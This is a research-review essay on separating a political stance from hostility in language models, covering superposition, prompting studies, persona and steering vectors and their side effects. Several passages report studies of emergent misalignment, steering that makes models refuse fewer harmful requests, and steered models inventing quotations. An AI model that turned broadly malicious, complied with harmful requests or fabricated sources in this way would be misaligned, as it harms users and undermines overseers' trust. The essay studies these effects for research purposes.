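*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why directions overlap. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In one experiment, a small network fitted five features into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, once each feature was rarely active. The overlap causes interference, so an active feature makes others look slightly active too. If interference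 were only noise that training tries to minimise, there would be no particular reason for restrictionism to overlap more with hostility than with an unrelated topic such as gardening.

A model can benefit from giving similar directions to features that occur together in text, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that appeared together in passages of text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and far fewer dimensions. The network arranged related words so that their overlap was useful. For example, seeing "December" in a passage helped it to reconstruct "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the surrounding words than from the word alone. If insults and arguments for lower immigration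 often appear in the same passages, training could make their directions more similar for the same reason.

The amount of overlap depended on how many dimensions the network had. Related words formed distinct clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. The clusters came back when the researchers added weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights and that developers also use for language models. Larger language models might therefore separate a stance from the views that usually accompany it better than small ones do. That is a guess, because larger models also represent far more features, and a network that reconstructs word lists is much simpler than a language model.

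If the directions for stance and hostility overlap, cancelling the hostility also weakens the effect on stance. Suppose the stance vector a and the hostility vector b have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that each trait's effect on later layers depends on how far the activation extends along its direction. Adding a then raises the stance by 1 and hostility by 0.5. Subtracting 0.5b cancels the hostility, but the remaining vector, a − 0.5b, extends only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 along a. The developer loses a quarter of the effect on stance and has to steer 1.33 times as strongly to restore it. In general, if the cosine similarity is c, 1 − c² of the effect on stance remains.

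| Cosine of stance and hostility | Stance effect left after removing hostility | Strength needed to restore it | Total size of the restored change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 times | 1.15 times |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times |

In this model, a developer can separate the two traits whenever the cosine between their directions is below 1. The steering change this requires is small until the directions nearly coincide, and then it grows steeply. Larger changes can push activations outside their usual range and degrade the writing.

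Personality traits can also be hard to steer separately. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for some traits overlapped, including those for agreeableness and openness. Making all the directions perpendicular reduced the overlap but substantially weakened the steering, so the researchers separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model toward nervousness also made it more careless. The increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness.

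Angles between vectors do not fully predict how steering changes behaviour, though. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two of the vectors had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait affected others. So a developer who finds that the stance and hostility directions are almost at right angles still has to read, or at least score, what the steered model writes.

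### The claim that the two are inseparable

Some people think a model cannot learn a view without its fringe, at least when the view is opposition to "woke" values. In July 2025, shortly after Grok's antisemitic posts, Cooper argued in *The American Prospect* that training a model to be anti-woke would "activate every antisocial association in the English language". In Cooper's view, models sound woke because developers train them to be kind, truthful and free of bigotry, so training them to be anti-woke brings out the opposite traits. Cooper cites the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general.

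The argument has two premises that need separate evidence. One is that anti-woke views are associated with cruelty and bigotry in text, and that models learn this association. The other is that developers can't undo the association. Cooper writes that fine-tuning cannot remove such groupings and that adjusting every parameter would degrade or break the model. A new model trained on conservative text without Nazi content would be very expensive, and weaker because it would have less training data.

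The evidence linking political views to hostile language is mixed. In Fulay and Roy's data, the right was more hostile on immigration and the left on health, while Hanley and Durumeric found almost no link between political position and toxicity. If models learn whatever occurs together in text, the risk of learning hostility along with a view should vary by topic and affect the left as well as the right.

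The effect of training a model to be "anti-woke" also depends on what the term means. A developer who rewards a model for mocking minorities is training it to be hostile and should expect that result. Careful arguments for lower immigration contain no such hostility. The insecure-code result doesn't settle how training on them would affect a model, because it came from training on a harmful act, secretly putting flaws in someone's program, rather than on a political opinion.

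The second premise is much weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a broadly misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment. This contradicts the idea that fine-tuning can't reverse such a change. But it doesn't show that a developer can remove hostility and keep a political stance, because the benign examples might have undone everything the model had learned.

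Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming harmful in general, if the developer penalises it during training for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, models tended toward the general solution, which fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances. If the same holds for politics, a model could learn a stance without its fringe but might need extra pressure during training to do so.

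Cooper's own example also suggests that a view can be separated from its fringe. In it, arithmetic turns the vector for "uncle" into something close to the vector for "aunt". The usual method, which Elhage and colleagues describe for "king" and "queen", is to subtract the vector for "man" and add the vector for "woman". This changes the gender and keeps the rest of the meaning, even though every king in the training text was a man.

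Two traits that are correlated in a model's training data can still be separable. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained thousands of small image models, many of them on data in which two properties were correlated, such as an object's size and the angle of view. The models tended to mix the two properties in their internal representations. The researchers also proved that, under a standard assumption, a model of this type that fits correlated data perfectly must mix them. Yet the models could still generate combinations absent from the training data, and a small number of labelled examples was enough to separate the properties after training.

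*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) separated two traits that always occurred together. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it for testing. The model then answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Speaker inference would explain this well, since Spanish written on instruction is not evidence about the speaker.

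Separating two traits can be harder when the unwanted one is more serious. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on malicious answers written entirely in capitals and tried to block only the malice. A moderate version of the same technique cut the malice score from 91.9 to 31.5 out of 100, but it also cut the share of text in capitals from 99.4% to 54.8%. Stronger versions blocked nearly all the malice and most of the capitals. Their setup differed from Tan and colleagues' in ways that made it suppress the harmless trait more. Even so, a developer who tries to remove hostility from a restrictionist model could lose some of the restrictionism too.

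Capital letters and Spanish are also easy to separate, because pretraining data contains plenty of each without the other. Common political views are probably similarly easy to separate from their fringes, because a large corpus contains a lot of calm conservative and socialist writing. A view that almost nobody defends calmly may be harder to separate, because the model would have seen few examples of the combination the developer wants.

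An experiment could test both premises. A developer would train one copy of a model on calm, ordinary arguments for a stance, another on hostile arguments for the same stance, and a control copy on neutral text. The calm and hostile copies should shift equally in stance. If Cooper's argument is right, the calm copy will become clearly more hostile or extreme than the control, including on topics the training text never mentioned. If only the hostile copy does, the cause is the manner of the examples rather than the stance. The developer should repeat the test with left-wing and non-political views, because a result for one view might be peculiar to it.

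To test whether the link is permanent, the developer would try several ways of making the hostile copy less hostile. If the stance always weakened in proportion, that would be evidence that the two can't be separated. A single method that removed the hostility and left the stance in place would be enough to show that they can be.

Similar experiments could help tell the mechanisms apart. If speaker inference is the main cause, context that explains the hostility, such as a request for a villain's speech, should reduce the spillover even when the text is unchanged. If the cause is a confounded average, balancing the comparison texts should be enough to remove the spillover. If the directions overlap, some hostility would remain even after careful balancing, and removing it would weaken the stance, though probably by less in larger models.

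## Prompting a model to take a side

Prompting is the easiest way to test whether a model becomes hostile when it takes a stance. A researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without a partisan instruction, then compare the answers. But most studies that have done this recorded only multiple-choice answers, which have no tone.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared how the forum changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with how it had changed over the same months a year earlier. The title seems to mean that models take sides politely, but the researchers did not prompt a model or generate any text.

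The slant score ran from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) and was based on matching phrases to speeches in Congress, where Democrats talk more about "gun violence" and Republicans more about "illegal immigrants". A version of Detoxify scored toxicity. The hostility score measured how close a comment's words were in meaning to the word "hate".

Comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 further left, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 further right. Wang and colleagues consider these shifts substantial because they would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% for its side. Hostility fell by about 0.004, against an average of 0.504, and toxicity fell by about 0.002, against an average of 0.173, which is only about 1% of the average in each case.

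Even these small changes may not come from text that a model wrote. Slant increased mostly among people who rarely commented, and their writing also started to look more like ChatGPT's. Toxicity fell mainly among frequent commenters, whose writing showed little sign of becoming more like ChatGPT's. Comments that the researchers classed as human-written also became more civil. The researchers suggest that people picked up ChatGPT's politeness, but something else that happened that winter could also explain the change.

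The researchers also probably couldn't tell which comments were human-written. Their detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the sample predated ChatGPT. The study is decent evidence that a forum can become more partisan and slightly more civil at the same time, but weak evidence about what a model does when asked to take a side.

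### Party labels and real tweets

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, compared text generated by models with what real people had written. They picked 1,186 users of X who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election, and had six models reply to the same tweets those users had answered. One version of the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other gave the user's name, bio and 30 of their tweets, without stating the leaning. They counted a reply as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic by this measure.

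When the prompt gave only the political leaning, all six models wrote few toxic replies, but most also expressed the stance weakly. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, about 45% of its replies took the Republican side, compared with 95% when the prompt included the tweets. Adding the tweets also raised toxicity, and Google's models wrote toxic replies more often than the real users did. Most models' replies were more toxic than the typical tweet in their prompt, and those from Google's models often matched or exceeded the most toxic one.

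The stronger stance may not have caused the hostility, because the tweets gave the model both more information about the user's politics and examples of the user's tone. The prompt presented those examples as a guide to how the model should write, so a model that followed it would be ruder when imitating a rude user, whatever the user's politics.

Imitation alone doesn't explain why the models overshot. Nudo and colleagues call this overshooting "generative exaggeration", and it affected harmless traits too. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in human ones, and some campaign hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common. Models may therefore exaggerate whatever stands out in a set of tweets, including rudeness. The models in the study caricatured users on both sides, especially those on the right.

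The larger of the two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was an exception. Given only a leaning, it wrote a high proportion of partisan replies and few toxic ones. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can take a side in its own words without becoming rude. The scores may understate how often other models did the same, because a reply counted as partisan only if it openly supported a party or its candidate. A reply that argued for lower immigration without mentioning either would have counted as neutral.

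A follow-up experiment could show the models only each user's calm tweets. If the replies stayed partisan and toxicity fell back to its earlier level, the tone of the examples had caused the increase. If toxicity stayed high, that would be evidence that the models associate the stance itself with hostility.

Older models showed some sign of such an association. For *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024), He, Guo and colleagues asked 36 models for tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, specifying a liberal viewpoint, a conservative one or none, and compared the emotions in them with those in real tweets. When given a liberal viewpoint or none, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model wrote about mask mandates with much less anger and disgust than people did, and with more optimism. The conservative prompt brought out more negative emotions.

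He and colleagues interpret this as a bias that associates conservatives with negative feelings. The topic may be partly responsible, because people who oppose a mandate are likely to have more to complain about than people who support it. A fairer test would add policies that conservatives support and liberals oppose. The conservative prompt also made the emotions in the models' answers more like those in real tweets from both sides, so the other answers may have been unusually cheerful. An angry tweet about a policy also doesn't necessarily express contempt for anyone.

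### How far a prompt moves a model's opinions

Multiple-choice tests still show how easily a prompt changes a stance and which other opinions change with it. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, on a 70-item political questionnaire. Each model answered first without a persona and then with each of twelve personas, supplied as system prompts of 70 to 250 words. The personas were economically left, economically right, socially authoritarian or socially libertarian, each in three strengths.

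The choice of prompt explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The prompt's share is high partly because the researchers made the personas so different, but the model's share would have been larger if one model had resisted the prompts. Prompt length doesn't explain the shifts, because a long persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points on scales from 0 to 100, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most extreme personas.

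Models also gave the neutral answer much less often with a persona. The rate fell from 37.93% without one to 1.92% with the most radical economic-left persona. The format may exaggerate the change, because it leaves no room to explain a mixed view.

More extreme prompts did not always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the radical left persona than with the middle-strength one. Bućan and colleagues leave several explanations open:

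- Safety training may resist extreme prompts.
- The prompt may push the model past the range of positions it learned in training, where more pressure has little effect or backfires.
- The wording of the prompt or the limits of the questionnaire may be responsible.

They argue that the models weren't simply agreeing with the prompt, since stronger prompts should then have produced stronger answers. Quiet refusal doesn't fit either, because the models rarely chose the neutral option. But a model that simply agreed with a stronger prompt might still not get a more extreme score. For example, a model faithfully playing a revolutionary might reject a statement in favour of higher taxes because it leaves private wealth in place, and a questionnaire could score that as a move to the right. The answers were also already within about 8 points of the leftmost score on average, so they had little room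 to go further. Asking the models to explain their answers would help settle this.

A developer who makes a prompt more strident may not shift the model's stance any further, though the tone could still change. The stronger personas in this study combined more extreme views with more uncompromising language, so even a version of the study with written answers would need to vary the two separately.

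The study also helps to explain why models can look easier to push to the right. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved them 52 points on average, and the left-wing one moved them 38. The difference arose mainly because six of the seven models started on the economic left and so had more room to move right. The left-wing persona still brought the models closer to its extreme than the right-wing persona did to its own.

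*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* reports a similar asymmetry in seven open models. The researchers added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each of 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, then had the models answer the Political Compass Test as those people. The table gives the average change in score when a label was added. Each axis runs from −10 to 10, and positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or toward authoritarian social views.

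| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
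| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The "right-authoritarian" label always worked as intended. The "left-libertarian" label made every model more socially libertarian, but it moved three of the four small models to the economic right. It moved Qwen2.5-7B further right than the "right-authoritarian" label did. These models may have associated "libertarian" with its American sense, support for free markets. Spelling out the position is safer because a short label can be ambiguous.

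### Opinions that the prompt never mentioned

Bućan and colleagues also tested four personas that stated a position on economics and on the power of government, but not on social questions such as tradition and progress. Each model's score on the social axis still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, compared with 50 to 83 on the economic axis. The authoritarian right-wing persona put all seven models on the traditional side, and the other three personas left them all on the progressive side.

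This is spillover, although part of it may come from the questionnaire, where a single item can count toward several axes. The models also had more trouble with less common combinations of views. When a prompt explicitly asked for free-market economics with progressive social views, or left-wing economics with traditional ones, the answers were 6 to 13 points further from the target than for more common pairings. We would expect both results if models infer what kind of person is speaking from a few stated opinions. A developer who wants to change only one opinion can list the others in the prompt, but the model may comply only partly.

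Even a description with no political label can shift a model's opinions. In *Political Ideology Shifts*, descriptions of people in business made the models' answers more economically right-wing, and descriptions of people interested in history made them more left-wing. Some descriptions contained political hints, such as an interest in anarchism, so occupations and hobbies may not fully explain the shifts.

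### Partisan judgement in neutral language

A model that takes a side may become less fair to the other side. When GPT-4o adopted a Republican identity in *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), its estimated support for Republican statements rose from −1.53 to 0.90, and its support for Democratic statements fell even more, from 2.43 to −0.54. A Democratic identity reduced its support for Republican statements by only 1.02, but that support was already negative. Disagreeing with a party's statements is still a stance, and it doesn't require contempt for the people who make them.

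A model that applies different standards to the two sides is more worrying. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested for this with 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that annotators had labelled hateful. They gave three text models persona descriptions that had produced extreme left-wing or right-wing answers on the Political Compass Test, then asked the models whether each post was hateful.

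With left-wing personas, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 70% of the attacks on liberals as hateful and 63% of those on right-wingers. With right-wing personas, it flagged 51% and 76%. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same favouritism, though its gap for attacks on right-wingers was smaller. In the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group, which suggests a lower threshold for calling something hateful rather than a bias toward one side.

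The usual checks would miss this. On a general set of 10,000 statements, personas changed the accuracy of these three models by at most 1.3 percentage points. A toxicity classifier would find nothing, because the model outputs only a label. Suppose a debating app prompts a model to argue for lower immigration and reuses the prompt when the model moderates users' comments. The model could be polite and still let through more abuse of the other side. Developers should test a partisan prompt on every task the model will perform with it, including those that involve no argument.

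### Whether politeness hides a link

Post-trained models can evidently become more partisan without becoming much more toxic. One explanation is that they represent stance and hostility separately enough for a prompt to change only the stance. Another is that the prompt also activates some hostility, but politeness training keeps it out of the answer. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from outputs alone, because both predict answers that are partisan but polite.

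The difference may not matter much to a developer who only uses prompts, as long as the model stays polite. But the 30 tweets in Nudo and colleagues' prompts were enough to make some models less polite. The difference matters more to a developer who plans to fine-tune, because further training could wear away the politeness and expose whatever it was covering.

Almost all of the base models (models with no post-training) that He and colleagues tested wrote with nearly the same emotions whether the prompt asked for a liberal or a conservative tweet. The team acknowledges that its prompts may have caused this. A base model continues documents, so the opening of a magazine essay arguing for lower immigration might steer it better than a label would. Researchers could compare how often the model writes insults after that opening and after an equally calm one for the opposite view.

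There is some evidence that biases between groups can be deeply embedded in a model. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) examined four GPT-2 and Llama models, which continued sentences about "us" more positively than matching sentences about "them". The researchers traced this difference to a small share of the models' internal connections. Intervening on those connections reduced the bias but substantially worsened the models' general language performance.

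That bias concerned "us" and "them" rather than political parties, and the study did not test whether politeness training conceals it. The connections also changed with fine-tuning, so a link found in a base model might not remain after post-training. Researchers need to measure or change the model's activations directly to find out whether a particular stance is tied to hostility that a polite answer conceals.

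## Steering vectors for political views and their side effects

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations as it writes, without changing the prompt or the weights. This should be a good way to test whether a political stance brings hostility with it, because researchers can strengthen the vector gradually and watch the tone, and the prompt contains no rude tweets for the model to copy. So far, most studies have measured only how the model's political views change.

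### Building a political vector

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages. They steered only one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, and in only five languages. Their method works on attention heads, the small components in each layer that pass information between words. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. The procedure has five steps:

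1. Collect contrast texts. The researchers used a public dataset with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts.
2. Train a probe on every head. A probe is a simple classifier, and here it guesses from the head's output whether a text is liberal or conservative. The best one was right 90% of the time.
3. Keep the K heads that respond most to the difference. The main results use K = 256, a quarter of the total.
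4. For each of those heads, compute the difference of means between the two sides' texts and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction v.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of v to the output of each chosen head.

The last step follows the formula

new output = old output + α·σ·v

where σ is how much the head's output normally varies along v (its standard deviation), and α is the strength.

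With α = 25, the English answers moved toward the intended side under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The vectors came from English text, but they also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

A strength of 25 is very large, since it moves each head's output by 25 standard deviations. English answers stayed mostly usable, with an average of at most 1.4 irrelevant answers or refusals among the 62 questions. In Turkish, steering toward the liberal side raised the average from 0.6 to 32.8, so fewer than half of the questions had a usable answer. In Romanian, steering toward the conservative side raised it from 2.9 to 25.6.

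Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) did similar work at almost the same time in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They also trained probes on attention heads, but steered with the probes' weights instead of the difference of means. Their probes predicted ideology on a scale that political scientists use to rank members of Congress from liberal to conservative.

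Gurgurov and colleagues did not measure hostility, and the Political Compass Test could not have detected it. They also mention no hostility score when describing Kim, Evans and Schein's study. If one side's texts in the dataset were angrier, the vectors would have picked up some of that anger without anyone noticing.

### A direction learned from politicians' tweets

Free writing can reveal side effects that a questionnaire can't. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama-3.1-8B and trained a probe at each of the 32 layers to tell Republican authors from Democratic ones. Tam then steered the model at layer 18, where the partisan direction was stable and enough layers remained for the change to influence the text.

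The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945, which means it had a 94.5% chance of ranking a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the plain difference of means scored only 0.715. Tam concludes that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions, which a line between two averages can't capture. But the best direction for recognising a trait isn't necessarily the best for steering it. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the difference of means partly because earlier research had found that it steered better than probe weights.

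Tam tested the direction on 150 openings such as "Medicare for All would", moving the activations by 15% to 30% of their size. The model described universal coverage as fairer and more effective when steered left, and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

Some of the other printed examples are more mixed. When steered to the right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, this time citing medical associations. It also called packing the Supreme Court a power grab by Trump, then defended adding justices as constitutional. The direction may represent how each party's politicians talk as much as what they believe.

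The steered model also made things up. At the lowest strength, it quoted a real Republican congressman predicting a tax increase of 20–30%, but Tam could not trace the quotation. Such inventions fail the accuracy requirement even when the tone is civil. Steering may not be the only cause, because the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction instead of strengthening it.

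Tam also describes shifts in tone, including vocabulary, argumentative style and emotional charge. The model called Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" when steered left and "the radical left" when steered right. Both phrases are partisan, but neither is especially hostile. The tweets were labelled by party, not stance, so the steering direction could include any difference between the parties' tweets, such as how angry they were.

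### Narrower vectors

A single left–right vector can also change opinions that the developer wanted to leave alone. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that people usually call France's National Front far right, although it supports some left-leaning economic policies. In Llama-3-8B, the activations for right-leaning statements about markets were mixed up with those for left-leaning statements about civil liberty. A vector that combines such statements might shift a model's opinions on free speech when the developer only wanted it to favor lower taxes.

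Hu and colleagues therefore built separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, using about 10,000 statements on 17 topics. They tested the vectors in eight models and could steer the answers toward either side. These vectors are still fairly broad. The diplomatic one, for instance, covers both immigration and foreign policy. Splitting politics by topic also doesn't keep hostility out of the vectors, unless the left and right statements match in tone and extremity.

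Another approach is to have the model write its own contrast texts. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts. A language model takes a short description of the trait and writes system prompts that encourage it, others that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the same questions with both kinds of prompt, and a judge model removes answers that did not follow the prompt. The persona vector is the difference of means between the remaining answers with the trait and those without it.

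The traits were not fully independent. How far fine-tuning moved a model along one trait's vector predicted that trait best, but it often predicted the others too. Chen and colleagues also add persona vectors during training to stop a model from acquiring a trait, a method they call preventative steering.

A developer could make an immigration vector in the same way, by prompting the model to argue calmly for lower immigration and then for higher immigration, again calmly. A second judge could score each answer for hostility, and the developer could keep only pairs with similar scores. The model might still draw on its stereotype of a restrictionist, as it did in the prompting experiments when it added opinions the prompts hadn't mentioned, so the developer would also need to check how extreme the answers are.

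### Political views that shifted by accident

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested systematically for side effects of steering, but they did not steer models' political views. They steered three small models to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They then measured the models' other behaviors, including whether they agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning statements.

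Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political views to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Hallucination here means contradicting the text in front of the model, or answering when the text doesn't support an answer. Across the models, the shifts were as large as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. A developer who finds no side effects in one model therefore can't assume that the same method will be safe in another.

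The benchmark also asks models whether they agree with toxic statements about demographic groups. This is closer to a test of extremity than of tone. Llama did much worse on this test after Siu and colleagues steered it to refuse less, while Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed.

Llama also became far more biased on the same test after one version of the steering against hallucination. This may be unrelated to the model's move to the right, since the political swings were largest in a different version of the experiment. The steering that increased the bias also made Llama comply with more harmful requests, so weakened safety training could explain the bias.

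Siu and colleagues summarise side effects with an entanglement score, the root mean square of the changes on every test that the steering did not target. The score for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement was above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models, while the score for reasoning was always below 2%. A developer who tested only the steered model's reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

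Two safeguards helped. One was to reject any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The other was to steer only when the prompt resembled those the vector was meant for. In politics, this condition could limit a restrictionist vector to questions about immigration, which might protect the model's views on abortion but would not make its answers about immigration any less hostile.

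### The cross-effect matrix

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour.

Take the cell for the effect of steering initiative on empathy. The researchers first find the range of strengths at which the model still writes coherently. They choose five evenly spaced strengths within it and generate four answers at each, for each of 96 prompts. A judge model rates the empathy of every answer from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fit a straight line through the ratings as the strength increases, and then they average the 96 slopes. The reported effect is

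effect = width of the range × average slope

If steering strength ranges from −0.05 to 0.05 and empathy rises by 3 points per unit of strength, empathy rises by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points across the full range.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant effect, and a typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. Steering tended to make the model either elaborate more or become terser, and this single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A political vector could also change how much the model elaborates, and readers might mistake a terse answer for a rude one.

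None of the 67 behaviours is political, toxic or hostile, so the matrix has no figure for how political steering affects hostility. The closest behaviours are empathy, de-escalation and keeping a consistent tone, and none of them appears in the paper's list of the strongest effects.

It does show that side effects can depend on which behaviour the researcher steers. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarly, a model that drifts to the right when made hostile wouldn't necessarily become hostile when steered to the right.

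This asymmetry also means that the angle between two vectors can't fully predict side effects, because the angle is the same whichever vector comes first. Measures of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict side effects without steering the model at all. Their method uses ordinary text from the unsteered model to learn two things. One is a probe, r, that recognises a behaviour from the activations at a later layer. The other is a matrix, W, that predicts those later activations from the activations at the layer where steering would happen. The forecast for a steering vector v is

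predicted effect = (Wv)·r

This asks how far the vector, once it has passed through the intervening layers, points toward the behaviour.

The method's predictions are useful but rough. For the tenth of effects it predicted would be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Where vectors were available for both behaviours, comparing the angles between them did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. The method also identified only about a fifth of the effects that were actually large.

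Its main advantage is that it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour. A developer could train a hostility probe and use it to screen a political vector in advance. Training the probe would require hostile text, however, and a polite assistant writes very little of it. Even with a good forecast, the developer would mainly learn which traits to check first.

### How much politics overlaps with feeling

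In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared how models represent political views and emotional expression. A conceptor is a filter that keeps many directions, each with its own strength, whereas a steering vector has only one. The researchers fitted conceptors in five models, using 100 pairs of short sentences for each of three contrasts: positive and negative sentiment, left and right politics, and depression and its opposite.

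They then compared the 20 strongest directions for each concept. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of directions are at right angles, and 1 means they span the same space. The table gives averages across layers.

| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and politics | Depression and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.321 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.332 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
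| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.318 | 0.096 | 0.108 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

Sentiment and depression overlapped more with each other than either did with politics, in every model and at every layer. Politics still overlapped with them by more than the 0.005 to 0.01 expected for two random sets of 20 directions in models of this size. Some extra overlap is unsurprising, because all the examples are short English sentences.

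This is encouraging for changing a model's politics without changing the emotional tone of its text, but negative sentiment is different from hostility. "I feel bad today", one of the study's negative sentences, expresses no contempt for anyone. The political sentences were also calm, such as "I support student debt relief." Directions fitted to angry posts might overlap much more with negative sentiment.

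In a separate experiment, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered the models' writing and had a judge model decide whether the steered or the unsteered answer took the stronger political position. They told the judge that emotional tone and aggression alone did not make an answer more left- or right-leaning. This is a sensible way to measure stance, but it means the scores would not show whether steering had made the answers more aggressive.

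One of the printed examples suggests that the tone sometimes became more heated. When the user blames deregulation for an accident, the steered Llama model calls the lax rules "absolutely appalling", which is anger at a policy rather than at people. The researchers picked the example to illustrate stronger expression, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

### Why some vectors fail

In the same experiment, adding an ordinary steering vector, computed as a difference of means, strengthened the political position in only 13.7% of comparisons for left-leaning inputs and 10.7% for right-leaning ones. Conceptors that kept a single direction did so in 41.3% and 34.8%. Asking the model to express the position more strongly worked best, at 75.8% and 67.9%. Ties counted as failures for every method.

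The difference of means may fail because it doesn't account for how much the texts on each side vary among themselves. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues looked into this by amplifying each text's position along the line between the two averages. In 25 of 60 cases, most of the variation along that line came from the gap between the two sides, and amplification always strengthened the model's internal evidence for both sides. In the other 35, most of the variation was within the sides, and amplification strengthened both in only 13. The analysis was exploratory and used activations, not finished text, but developers could check where the variation comes from before they steer.

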